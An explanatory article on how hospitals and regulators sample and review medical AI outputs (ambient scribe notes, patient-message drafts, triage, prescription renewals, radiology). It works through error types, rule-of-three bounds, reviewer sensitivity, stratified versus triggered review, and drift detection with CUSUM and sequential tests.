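# Human review of safety-critical AI outputs in medicine: sampling rates, expert and crowd raters, and what regulators expect

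## What is being reviewed, and what is the review for?

Human review of medical AI means having a person check what an AI system produces for a patient's care, such as a clinical note, a reply to a patient's message, a renewed prescription or a marked-up scan. Hospitals, clinics and the companies that sell these systems use review to catch mistakes and learn how often they happen. Review matters most for safety-critical outputs, which could harm a patient if they are wrong and someone acts on them.

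The volume of AI output makes review difficult. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians produced 7,545 AI-drafted notes in two months. For *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues collected 146,681 patient messages with AI-drafted replies from about three months at Stanford Health Care. How much of this an expert should read depends on what can go wrong and what the review is meant to achieve.

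### Five kinds of output

The notes come from ambient scribes, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record, which the clinician then edits and signs. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and searched the resulting 565 notes for errors. In one chest-pain consultation the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note gave half the paracetamol dose the clinician specified. Two of the products wrote up telephone calls as though someone had physically examined the patient. In the simulated medication histories of *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe made the opposite allergy error, recording a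 prawn allergy as no known allergy.

Drafted replies to patients contain more varied errors, which Chen and colleagues needed 59 codes to classify. Some are obvious, such as the wrong name in the greeting. The worrying ones are in drafts that read smoothly, such as a courteous reply that never tells the patient to come in or omits the symptoms that should send them to hospital. Drafts that clinicians used had fewer errors than those they discarded (0.27 per draft against 0.69), but missed escalations and missing safety advice were slightly more common in the used drafts. That increase amounts to a handful of messages at most, because only 132 drafts were used, and the errors were labelled by an AI judge, a language model that grades another system's outputs. The pattern is still what one would expect if busy clinicians discard the drafts that look bad.

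When a system tells someone what to do or how urgently to seek care, the dangerous error is under-triage, such as sending a patient with an emergency home or to a clinic in two days' time. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. All 64 responses came from only two scenarios, an asthma attack and a diabetic emergency, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The tool made no under-triage errors on four textbook emergencies, including stroke. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports lower rates for newer models on high-risk respiratory questions, from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1. Rates vary between studies partly because the studies define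 under-triage differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest came from a study that counted under-triage only where it could do harm.

Prescription decisions produce very little text to review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows Doctronic's system to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The output is close to a yes or a no, and a wrong yes keeps a patient on a drug that someone should have stopped or adjusted. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill calls for a new review of the dose, side effects, contraindications and new interactions.

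*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) reproduces instructions for AI judges that list the usual errors in imaging reports: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, and a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference report does not make. Missing a collapsed lung, or reporting a misplaced feeding tube as correctly placed, can harm a patient within hours.

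### Errors that leave nothing to read

Many of these failures are omissions, which are hard to find because no sentence in the output is wrong. One of the census notes from Fox and colleagues recorded a prescription but no allergy status, although the clinician had asked about allergies and the patient had answered. Someone who has only the note can't tell whether the subject was ever raised. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on 100 cases built from primary-care doctors' real requests for a specialist's opinion, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

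So the reviewer needs something besides the output, which for a note is the recording or a good memory of the visit. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) points out that a clinician can delete a false statement on sight but must mentally reconstruct the visit to notice a gap, which brings back some of the work the scribe was meant to remove. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that AI judges did much better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This method still cannot recover a fact that nobody said aloud, because the transcript would not contain it.

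Physicians who review AI-proposed prescriptions can also miss information that the system failed to gather. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's system proposed and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. But they were judging the information that the system had gathered. If the system never learned that a patient was taking a second drug, a physician reading its summary would not learn it either. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) accordingly considers whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records.

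People can catch omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as planted outright mistakes. The difficulty of catching an omission depends largely on what the reviewer can compare the output with.

### Stopping an error and counting errors

Review has two purposes. In pre-release review, a person checks an output before it reaches the patient, the record or the pharmacy, in order to stop any error in that output. In a retrospective audit, a person checks outputs after someone has used them, in order to estimate how often errors occur and find patterns in them. The plan for the Utah pilot included both. According to Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, physicians would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy saw them, and would review every decision for the next 1,000 patients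 retrospectively. The review rate, the share of outputs that a person reviews, is 100% in both phases, but physicians can stop a bad renewal from reaching the pharmacy only in the first.

An audit usually checks only a fraction of outputs, and it can measure the error rate well without protecting patients from the errors. Suppose an AI system drafts 100,000 messages a year and 2,000 of them (2%) are unsafe. Auditors read a random 5% and judge every one correctly. They can expect to find about 100 unsafe messages among their 5,000, and can estimate the error rate to within about 0.4 percentage points with 95% confidence. The other 1,900 or so unsafe messages are among the 95,000 that nobody audited. The audit does not stop the 100 it finds either, because patients have already received them, so the most anyone can do is correct the record or call the patient.

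The precision of that estimate depends almost entirely on the number of messages read. Reading 5,000 out of a million would give nearly the same margin of error, but would leave 99.5% of the messages unread. How well review protects patients depends on the share of messages checked and whether they are checked in time to prevent harm.

An audit can protect later patients if somebody acts on it. One of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested repeatedly dropped the clinician's stated diagnosis, in 22 consultations and under both of its note templates, while the other two products never showed this pattern. A clinician who saw one such note would presumably add the diagnosis and move on. Someone who reads many notes together can see that the product's format is at fault, and the vendor can then fix it for everyone.

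Most places combine the two. Physicians at Davis formally assessed 356 of the 7,545 notes (4.7%) and were also supposed to review every note before approving it. Any protection for the other 95% therefore came only from that review.

### Severity, and who decides what counts

Counting unsafe outputs requires a rule for how severe an error must be to count. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to rate each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (potential for serious and imminent harm if nobody corrected it). An electrocardiogram reported as an echocardiogram got a 2, and an invented instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain got a 4. Each physician used their own judgment, and some of the ratings look debatable. A false statement that the patient was on methadone got a 3, while a failure to mention a CT scan that the clinician had discussed got a 5.

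Other scales are coarser. Fox and colleagues call an error critical if it would plausibly change clinical action or safety, supporting if it degrades the record without changing what happens next, and peripheral if it has no plausible consequence. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) sorts reports into those with clinically significant errors, those with only insignificant ones, and those acceptable without changes.

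Wu and colleagues designed their severity scale to treat omission and commission (doing the wrong thing) alike. Physicians rated every possible action in a case from 1 to 9 for appropriateness. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more is a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less is a harm of commission. Ratings of 3 and 7 indicate mild harm, 2 and 8 moderate, and 1 and 9 severe. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

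The resulting verdict is a reference label, the judgment on an output that everyone afterwards treats as correct, though the people who made it can be wrong. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) draws its QUEST framework from 142 earlier studies and lists comparison with human evaluators' labels as a way to measure accuracy. Studies differ in who supplies those labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues had three physicians set the correct triage level for each case, whereas Chen and colleagues relied on one physician for each message. Existing clinical documents are a poor substitute for such labels. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, most often a missing fact, though a concise note may leave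 facts out on purpose.

A measured error rate can depend more on the reviewer's standard than on the outputs. In their census of scribes, Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer the same candidate errors twice, changing only the instructions. It confirmed 9.3% of them under the strict instructions and 79.0% under the lenient ones. Human reviewers may vary less, but an error rate is of little use without the standard used to measure it.

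### A thousand outputs

With a reference label, one can measure the reviewer as well as the AI system. In a hypothetical example, a decent but fallible reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are unsafe.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags it | 15 | 49 | 64 |
| Reviewer passes it | 5 | 931 | 936 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Reviewer sensitivity is the share of unsafe outputs that the reviewer marks as unsafe, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of safe outputs that the reviewer marks as safe, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe, here 15 of 64, or about 23%. More than three in four flags are therefore false alarms. This happens because safe outputs are so common that a 5% error rate among them produces 49 false alarms, compared with 15 correct flags.

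Positive predictive value therefore rises as the problem becomes more common. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were unsafe, the same reviewer would flag 150 of them and 40 safe ones, and the value would be 79%. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports that AI alerts for bleeding in the skull had a positive predictive value of 49.6% to 60.8% among unselected emergency patients, and a higher one in groups where bleeds are common. Staff learn to ignore alerts that are usually wrong. *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a hospital model for predicting readmission that passed its standard accuracy test but was wrong most of the times it flagged a patient.

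A poor detector can also look excellent when the problem it looks for is rare. The reviewer missed a quarter of the unsafe outputs, yet 99.5% of the 936 outputs the reviewer passed are safe. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* reports a real case in which an AI system found three of four collapsed lungs among 346 chest X-rays, and 99.7% of its all-clears for that condition were correct.

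For pre-release review, the main concern is the 5 unsafe outputs that go through. An audit can also overstate the error rate, because the share of outputs flagged is 6.4% when the true rate is 2%. If the sensitivity and specificity are known, the auditor can calculate the true rate by adding the specificity to the flagged share, subtracting 1, and dividing the result by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Here that gives 0.014 divided by 0.70, which is 2%.

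Sensitivity is harder to measure than positive predictive value because someone has to re-read the outputs that the reviewer passed. Re-checking only the flagged outputs gives the positive predictive value. When Fox and colleagues showed clinicians a sample of the errors their method had confirmed, one clinician upheld 20 of 21 and another upheld all 12 in a separate set. These results strongly suggest that the method raised few false alarms, but they don't measure how many errors it missed.

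### How many, which ones, and who reads them

What a review can show depends on how many outputs people read, which outputs they read, and who reads them. Reading more outputs allows a more precise estimate and makes a rare failure more likely to appear in the sample.

How outputs are selected for review can change what an error rate means. In the Stanford work, a physician found errors in 57 of 100 drafted replies. That figure does not estimate the error rate across all drafts, because Chen and colleagues filled about half of the sample with messages that their AI judge had flagged, and the judge flagged only about a fifth of the larger set. The design was reasonable for comparing the judge with a physician, since it supplied plenty of errors. A hospital that wanted the overall error rate would need a random sample, or would have to weight flagged and unflagged messages by their shares of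 the larger set.

Davis had the physicians who conducted the visits review the draft notes, typically about four hours later. Because they remembered the visit, they could notice a missing symptom without a recording, which an outside expert could not. But they were also judging drafts of their own notes by their own standards of severity. A crowd rater, someone without clinical qualifications who rates outputs through an online platform, would have neither the memory of the visit nor the training to know what the note should contain.

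## How many outputs must be reviewed to find a rare, dangerous error?

Suppose one in every 1,000 of an AI system's outputs is unsafe, and auditors read outputs at random and judge each one correctly. The first output they read is safe with probability 0.999, the first two are both safe with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. For an error rate p, all of the first n outputs are safe with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one error in n reviews is

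1 − (1 − p)^n

If one output in 1,000 has an error, a sample of 1,000 outputs contains one error on average. Some samples contain two or three, and 37% contain none. Auditors need to review 2,995 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

| Error rate | Reviews for a 50% chance of seeing an error | Reviews for a 95% chance | Reviews for a 95% chance if the reviewer misses half of all errors |
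|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 598 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 59,914 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 5,991,464 |

Errors that are ten times rarer take about ten times as many reviews to find. With 250 patients, the first phase of the Utah pilot was unlikely to show an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases.

Veterinary epidemiologists have worked on the same problem for decades, because a country that exports cattle may have to show that its herds are free of a disease without testing every animal. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that surveyors first choose a "design prevalence", the infection rate the survey must be able to detect. Hospital auditors likewise have to choose the error rate they need to detect before they can say how many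 outputs to review.

### What a clean sample shows

If n reviews turn up no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 3/n. This bound is the rate p at which n reviews would have only a 5% chance of finding no errors, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb after an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the report, the true rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations or 12 in 100.

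If a hospital audits 500 outputs in a month and finds nothing wrong, the upper bound on the rate of unsafe outputs is 0.6%. If the system produced 10,000 outputs that month, as many as 60 could have been unsafe.

*Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow* (Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hospital used GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, to read the colonoscopy records of 118,181 patients and extract how soon each should return. In a first test on 100 patients, the model agreed with the clinicians every time. By the rule of three, up to 3% of its answers could still have been wrong, which would affect about 3,500 patients. A larger test on 326 notes found two in which the model had invented a colonoscopy interval, in one case by using the interval for a clinic visit. Automated checks for invalid or implausible values then found failures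 that occurred about once in 1,000 records and others that occurred about once in 10,000. In some of these, the model had read the calendar year of the next colonoscopy as the number of years to wait.

A sample of 100 can still be useful when errors are common. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, Lange, Mardi and colleagues (2026) studied a public chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease. Clinicians reviewed 100 random conversations from those an AI judge had rated good and found clinically critical errors in four. At a true rate of 4%, a sample of 100 has a 98% chance of containing at least one error. But it gives only a rough estimate of the rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6% to 9.8% in this study.

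The 95% upper bound is a limit on the error rate and a poor estimate of the rate itself. Someone who treated it as the rate would conclude that a product with 30 clean reviews is a hundred times as dangerous as one with 3,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds for caution can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with other knowledge about the likely rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance uses the rule of three to assign frequencies to side effects that nobody saw in the trials, which can make a side effect look more common than it is.

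Finding one error does not prove that the error rate is above the level the auditors chose. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same point about animal disease. If the true rate is one in 10,000, a sample of 2,995 outputs has a 26% chance of containing at least one error.

Estimating how often an error occurs requires more reviews than detecting it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which proposes audits of the errors that clinicians and AI models share, suggests reviewing about 1,000 cases to detect a serious harm that occurs in 1% of them. The paper describes this sample size, in which auditors would expect to find ten events, as a minimum for detection rather than for precise estimation. If they found ten, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Auditors would need about 15,000 reviews to estimate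 a rate of one in 1,000 to within half its value.

### The number read and the share read

The detection formula contains the number of reviews but not the review rate. A 5% audit can therefore be powerful or nearly useless, depending on how many outputs the system produces. Here one output in 1,000 is unsafe:

| Outputs per month | Reviews at 5% | Unsafe outputs | Chance of finding at least one | Chance of finding a particular one |
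|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 40% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 99% | 5% |

If D unsafe outputs exist and auditors read a share f of all outputs, each unsafe output has probability f of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − f)^D. For a single unsafe output, the chance is f, whether the system produced 1,000 outputs or a million.

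Small clinics must review a larger share of their outputs to find a rare error. To have a 95% chance of finding the one unsafe output among 1,000, auditors must read 950. For the same chance of finding at least one of ten among 10,000, they must read about 2,590. This is fewer than the 2,995 they would need with an unlimited supply of outputs and the same error rate, because each safe output they set aside raises the share of unsafe ones among the rest. Clinics that use the same system could pool their audits if it behaves similarly at each one.

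### Missed errors and false alarms

An audit detects an unsafe output only if the output is sampled and the reviewer recognises it as unsafe. If a proportion p of outputs are unsafe and reviewers recognise a proportion s of those, the detection rate is p × s. At 50% sensitivity, the number of reviews required doubles from 2,995 to 5,990, and the upper bound on the error rate after 500 reviews with no errors found rises from 0.6% to 1.2%. Real sensitivity may be even lower. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

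Reviewing more outputs makes up for lapses of attention, but it does not help with an error the reviewer cannot see, such as a second drug that the system never asked about, because sensitivity to that error is close to zero.

Even reviewing every output may not be enough to find a rare error. The online sample-size calculator from Ausvet, a veterinary epidemiology company, returns "n>N" when testing the whole population would not give the desired confidence. This happens mostly when the condition is rare and the test often misses it. If one of 1,000 outputs is unsafe and a reviewer catches half of the unsafe outputs they read, reviewing all 1,000 has only a 50% chance of finding it.

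False alarms can also hide rare errors. If a reviewer with 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads 3,000 outputs, three of them unsafe, the reviewer will flag about two of the unsafe outputs and 150 of the safe ones. If none were unsafe, the reviewer would still flag about 150. Distinguishing an unsafe rate of one in 1,000 from zero by the number of flags alone, with a 5% risk of error either way, would take roughly a million reviews, even with an exact figure for the reviewer's specificity.

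When a disease-elimination programme is close to success, false positives can make it hard to confirm that infection is rare. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* considers a test with 98% specificity and a rule that requires 99% confidence that fewer than 1% of people are infected. In a region with no infection, a survey of 500 people would pass only 33% of the time, while a survey of 5,000 would pass 98% of the time.

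The easier solution is to check each flagged output again. Meletis and colleagues note that surveillance programmes usually assume perfect specificity because, when an infection is rare, someone investigates each positive result until it is confirmed or ruled out. In the example above, a second clinician would re-read only about 152 outputs, but would not see the unsafe output that the first reviewer passed.

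### Errors that come in clusters

An AI system may fail mainly with one drug, at one site or for one clinician's style of speech. The detection formula still holds if auditors draw individual outputs at random from the whole pool. But they often use a more convenient method, such as picking a few clinics and reading many outputs from each, and the formula then overstates the chance of finding an error.

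In a hypothetical group of 20 equally busy clinics that share an AI scribe, one output in 1,000 is unsafe, but all the unsafe outputs come from a single clinic, where the rate is one in 50. Auditors who read 3,000 outputs drawn at random from all 20 clinics have a 95% chance of finding an unsafe one. If they instead pick ten clinics at random and read 300 outputs at each, their chance is about 50%, because half the time they don't pick the clinic with the unsafe outputs. Reading more outputs at the ten clinics would hardly improve that chance.

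Statisticians measure the information lost to clustering with the design effect, 1 + (b − 1)ρ (Stevenson, 2021, *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*). Here b is the number of units sampled from each cluster, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike units in the same cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the actual sample size divided by the design effect. If auditors read 50 notes from each of 60 clinicians and ρ is 0.05, the top of Stevenson's typical range for non-communicable diseases, the design effect is 3.45. The 3,000 notes then provide about as much information as 870 independent ones. If the audit finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.34% instead of 0.1%. This adjustment is only a rough guide for very rare errors, and a hospital that starts using a scribe won't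 know its ρ.

Errors can also cluster by clinical question. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200 and found that each of the 15 riskiest questions produced a high-risk error in more than half of the models. Many models chose the same harmful answer. An audit with few cases of the kind that models often get wrong would look reassuring however many other cases it contained. The same problem arises with drugs. If 3,000 clean reviews are spread evenly over 100 drugs, each drug gets 30, and the upper bound on its error rate is about 10%.

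### Noticing that the error rate has changed

All these calculations assume that the error rate stays the same. A model update can change it, so audits that found no errors in the old version don't put a bound on the new version's error rate. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe monitoring after release as often manual, sporadic and reactive. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for it. Their paper covers predictive models and leaves out systems that generate text, because monitoring was unsolved even for the simpler predictive models.

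Suppose an update doubles the error rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000 at the hospital with 10,000 outputs a month and a 5% audit. On average, a perfect reviewer would find one error every two months before the update and one a month after it. A month with a single error wouldn't be unusual at either rate, so the hospital needs a rule for when to raise the alarm.

If it investigates whenever a month's audit turns up two errors, it will notice the change after 3.8 months on average. But it will also have a false alarm about every 11 months when nothing has changed. If it waits for three errors in a month, false alarms come only once in about 70 months, and the average delay grows to 12.5 months. Over that year the update produces about 125 additional unsafe outputs. More reviews shorten the delay without adding false alarms:

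| Reviews per month | Errors in a month that trigger an alarm | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3 | 70 months | 12.5 months |
| 5,000 | 11 | 73 months | 2.4 months |
| 10,000 | 18 | 70 months | 1.4 months |

The hospital could match the last row only by reviewing every output. Large changes are much easier to detect. If the update had raised the error rate tenfold, the 500-review audit with the three-error rule would have caught the increase in just over a month on average.

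Older studies of medical harm also needed large samples, even for fairly common harms. *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)* cites a study of children's care in 16 hospitals that planned to review 3,840 records over six years. That sample gave it an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a quarter in harms that occurred at a rate of 25 per 100 admissions.

### Control charts and repeated looks

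Counting errors separately each month can hide a cluster that spans two months, such as two errors at the end of March and two in early April. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by keeping a running score. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes its use in monitoring surgeons. The score starts at zero and never falls below it. Each error adds log(p₁/p₀), where p₀ is the normal error rate and p₁ is the rate that would cause concern. Each safe output adds log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is slightly negative. The chart signals an alarm when the score passes a set limit.

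For a doubling of the error rate from one in 1,000, an error adds 0.693 to the running total and a safe output subtracts 0.001, so about 690 safe outputs cancel one error. With the limit at about 2.4, four errors within some 350 reviews would set off the alarm. False alarms would again come about every 70 months, but the 500-review audit would detect the doubling after about nine months on average instead of 12.5. This would take no extra reviews, though it is still a long time for a fault to go unnoticed.

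A chart can also track a measure that needs no human review. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* used CUSUM charts to track how often AI tools reported each finding on chest X-rays, adjusting for patients' age and sex. A sudden rise or fall suggests a change, but the change may be in the patients rather than the tool.

For a one-time decision on whether the error rate has doubled, auditors can use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each review, they divide the probability of the results so far at the doubled rate by their probability at the original rate, and they stop once the ratio is high or low enough to decide. If the risks of a false alarm and of a missed doubling are each set at 5%, a test of fixed size needs about 16,000 reviews to distinguish a rate of two in 1,000 from one in 1,000. The sequential test needs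 on average about 7,000 if the rate has doubled and 8,600 if it hasn't. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the sequential test to combine AI judges with human reviewers. In the paper's simulations, this cut costs by up to 39% compared with using the cheaper of the two alone.

Tests that are repeated as data accumulate need special rules because each check is another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor runs an ordinary test each month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%, even when nothing has changed. A vendor who keeps checking the results and stops as soon as they look good is more likely to be falsely reassured. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) explains that an "anytime valid" test keeps the false-alarm risk below its limit no matter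 when the auditor decides to stop. At any given check, such a test usually requires stronger evidence than one planned for a single check.

Researchers have recently tried to keep that protection while using few human labels. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) supplemented human labels with AI-generated ones while monitoring a question-answering model. This produced alarms sooner, and the false-alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in quality, even when a trusted but expensive judge checked 30% of the outputs. Separate monitors for each topic detected it on the same budget. A hospital that tracks only an overall error rate could similarly miss a decline confined to one specialty.

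### One in a million

None of these methods is practical for finding a fatal error that occurs once in a million outputs. The hospital's 5% audit covers 6,000 outputs a year, so it would take about 500 years to have a 95% chance of including one with the error. At five minutes each, those three million reviews would take one full-time clinician about 140 years. The hospital would expect such an error only about once in eight years, but a product that generates 100 million notes a year would make 100 of them.

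Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, accept that failures this rare may never appear under a realistic sampling budget. They propose predicting, for each prompt, a minimum number of responses the model will probably produce before the first unsafe one. They tested this on toxic language, which software can score thousands of times, but a missed drug interaction is much harder to score automatically.

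Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well a run of tests with no failures can distinguish a given harm rate from half that rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 tests without a failure shift the odds between the two by less than a factor of two. If the higher rate is one in a million, they shift the odds by about 5%. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, people should stop asking for larger tests and look for other kinds of evidence. For a prescribing system, that might be proof that the software blocks any dose above a fixed maximum, or a search of the outputs where the error is most likely to occur.

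## Which outputs should experts read, and can an AI judge help choose?

Reviewers who can read only a few hundred of an AI system's outputs must choose which ones. They can draw a random sample from all the outputs. They can divide the outputs into groups, or strata, and draw a random sample from each, taking more from the groups where they expect problems. Or they can use triggered review, which means reading outputs that led to a complaint, set off a warning or were marked as risky by another AI system.

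A simple random sample gives an unbiased overall error rate, but reviewers spend most of their time reading outputs with nothing wrong. Triggered review usually finds more errors per hour but leaves the rest of the pool unexamined. With stratified sampling, auditors can find more errors than a simple random sample would and still get an unbiased overall rate, if they record each output's chance of being picked.

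### Reading more of the risky outputs

Suppose an AI system drafts 10,000 patient messages a month and clinicians can review 500. In 2,000 risky messages, the patient mentions a new symptom or a change of medicine, and the other 8,000 are routine. Unknown to the hospital, 80 of the risky messages (4%) and 32 of the routine ones (0.4%) are unsafe, or 1.12% of all messages.

A simple random sample of 500 messages would contain five or six unsafe ones on average. If the clinicians instead read 250 messages from each group, they can expect to find 11. But the unsafe rate in that sample would be 2.2%, about twice the true rate, because risky messages make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the pool.

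To correct for this, the auditors weight each reviewed message by 1 divided by its chance of selection. A risky message had a 1 in 8 chance, so it represents eight messages in the pool, while a routine message had a 1 in 32 chance and represents 32.

| | Risky | Routine |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the pool | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Messages reviewed | 250 | 250 |
| Weight | 8 | 32 |
| Unsafe messages found | 10 | 1 |
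| Estimated unsafe messages in the pool | 80 | 32 |

The estimates add up to 112 unsafe messages, or 1.12% of 10,000. An estimate from a real sample would rarely match the true figure exactly. But this method, called inverse-probability weighting, is right on average however the auditors divide their reviews, as long as every message had some chance of being selected.

Stratified sampling can also make the estimate more precise. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is 0.46 percentage points for the simple random sample and 0.39 for the stratified one. A simple random sample would need about 680 reviews to be as precise.

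But auditors can sample too many risky messages. If they read 450 risky messages and only 50 routine ones, they can expect to find 18 unsafe messages, but the standard error of the estimated unsafe rate rises to 0.73 percentage points. Each routine message they read represents 160, so finding a single unsafe one adds 1.6 percentage points to the estimate. Auditors might accept that if they mainly want examples to learn from, but they should not if they want to track the overall rate.

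### Why unflagged outputs need a random sample

Triggered review is the extreme case, because unflagged outputs have no chance of selection and weighting cannot correct for that. For example, two hypothetical hospitals each produce 10,000 outputs. At both, a trigger flags 500, and clinicians read them all and find 60 unsafe. The 9,500 unread outputs include another 40 unsafe ones at the first hospital and another 240 at the second. At both hospitals 12% of flagged outputs are unsafe, but the overall rate is 1% at the first and 3% at the second.

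The 12% is also an unreliable measure of change over time. A more sensitive trigger will probably flag more harmless outputs, so the error rate among flagged outputs will fall even though the AI system is no safer.

Reviewers also can't calculate the trigger's sensitivity from the flagged outputs alone. It was 60% at the first hospital and 20% at the second. Judging a test only by the results that someone chose to check is called verification bias, and Ham and colleagues cite a 1983 paper on it by Begg and Greenes.

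Clinicians could tell the hospitals apart by reading a random sample of unflagged outputs. In 300 from each hospital, they would expect to find one unsafe output at the first and seven or eight at the second. If they found none, the rule of three would still allow up to about 95 unsafe outputs among the 9,500. With 95, the trigger would have caught only 39% of all unsafe outputs.

### Complaints, edits and disagreement between models

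User complaints are an easy way to choose outputs for expert review, but they depend on the patient knowing that something went wrong. For example, a patient who is wrongly reassured about chest pain may not find out in time to complain.

Heavy edits can lead reviewers to a problem only if the clinician noticed it. When a clinician signs a note with a missing allergy, there is no edit to find. A clinician may also rewrite half a draft only because they disliked its tone. At Stanford, searching the discarded message drafts would not have found the missed escalations in the drafts that clinicians used.

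A model's own uncertainty can also trigger expert review. But Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, note that the usual ways to measure it require the model's training data, internal weights or intermediate outputs. Hospitals rarely have these for a commercial product.

The Stanford team therefore used disagreement between models. They trained five models to detect bleeding in the skull on CT scans and compared their answers with those of a commercial product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. On 2,919 scans the results were:

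| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

If any disagreement triggered a review, radiologists would re-read 1,302 scans (45% of the total) and find 454 of the product's 592 errors (77%). About a third of the flagged scans would contain real errors. The review would miss the other 138 errors, which would look like the safest cases because every model agreed on them. Judging by the published counts, 117 of these were bleeds that all six models missed. Most of the 138 involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled a bleed.

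Nearly half of these scans showed a bleed, far more than in most clinics, so the team recalculated the results for lower bleed rates and used a stricter trigger. It fired if at most two of the five models agreed with a reported bleed, or if none agreed with a report of no bleed.

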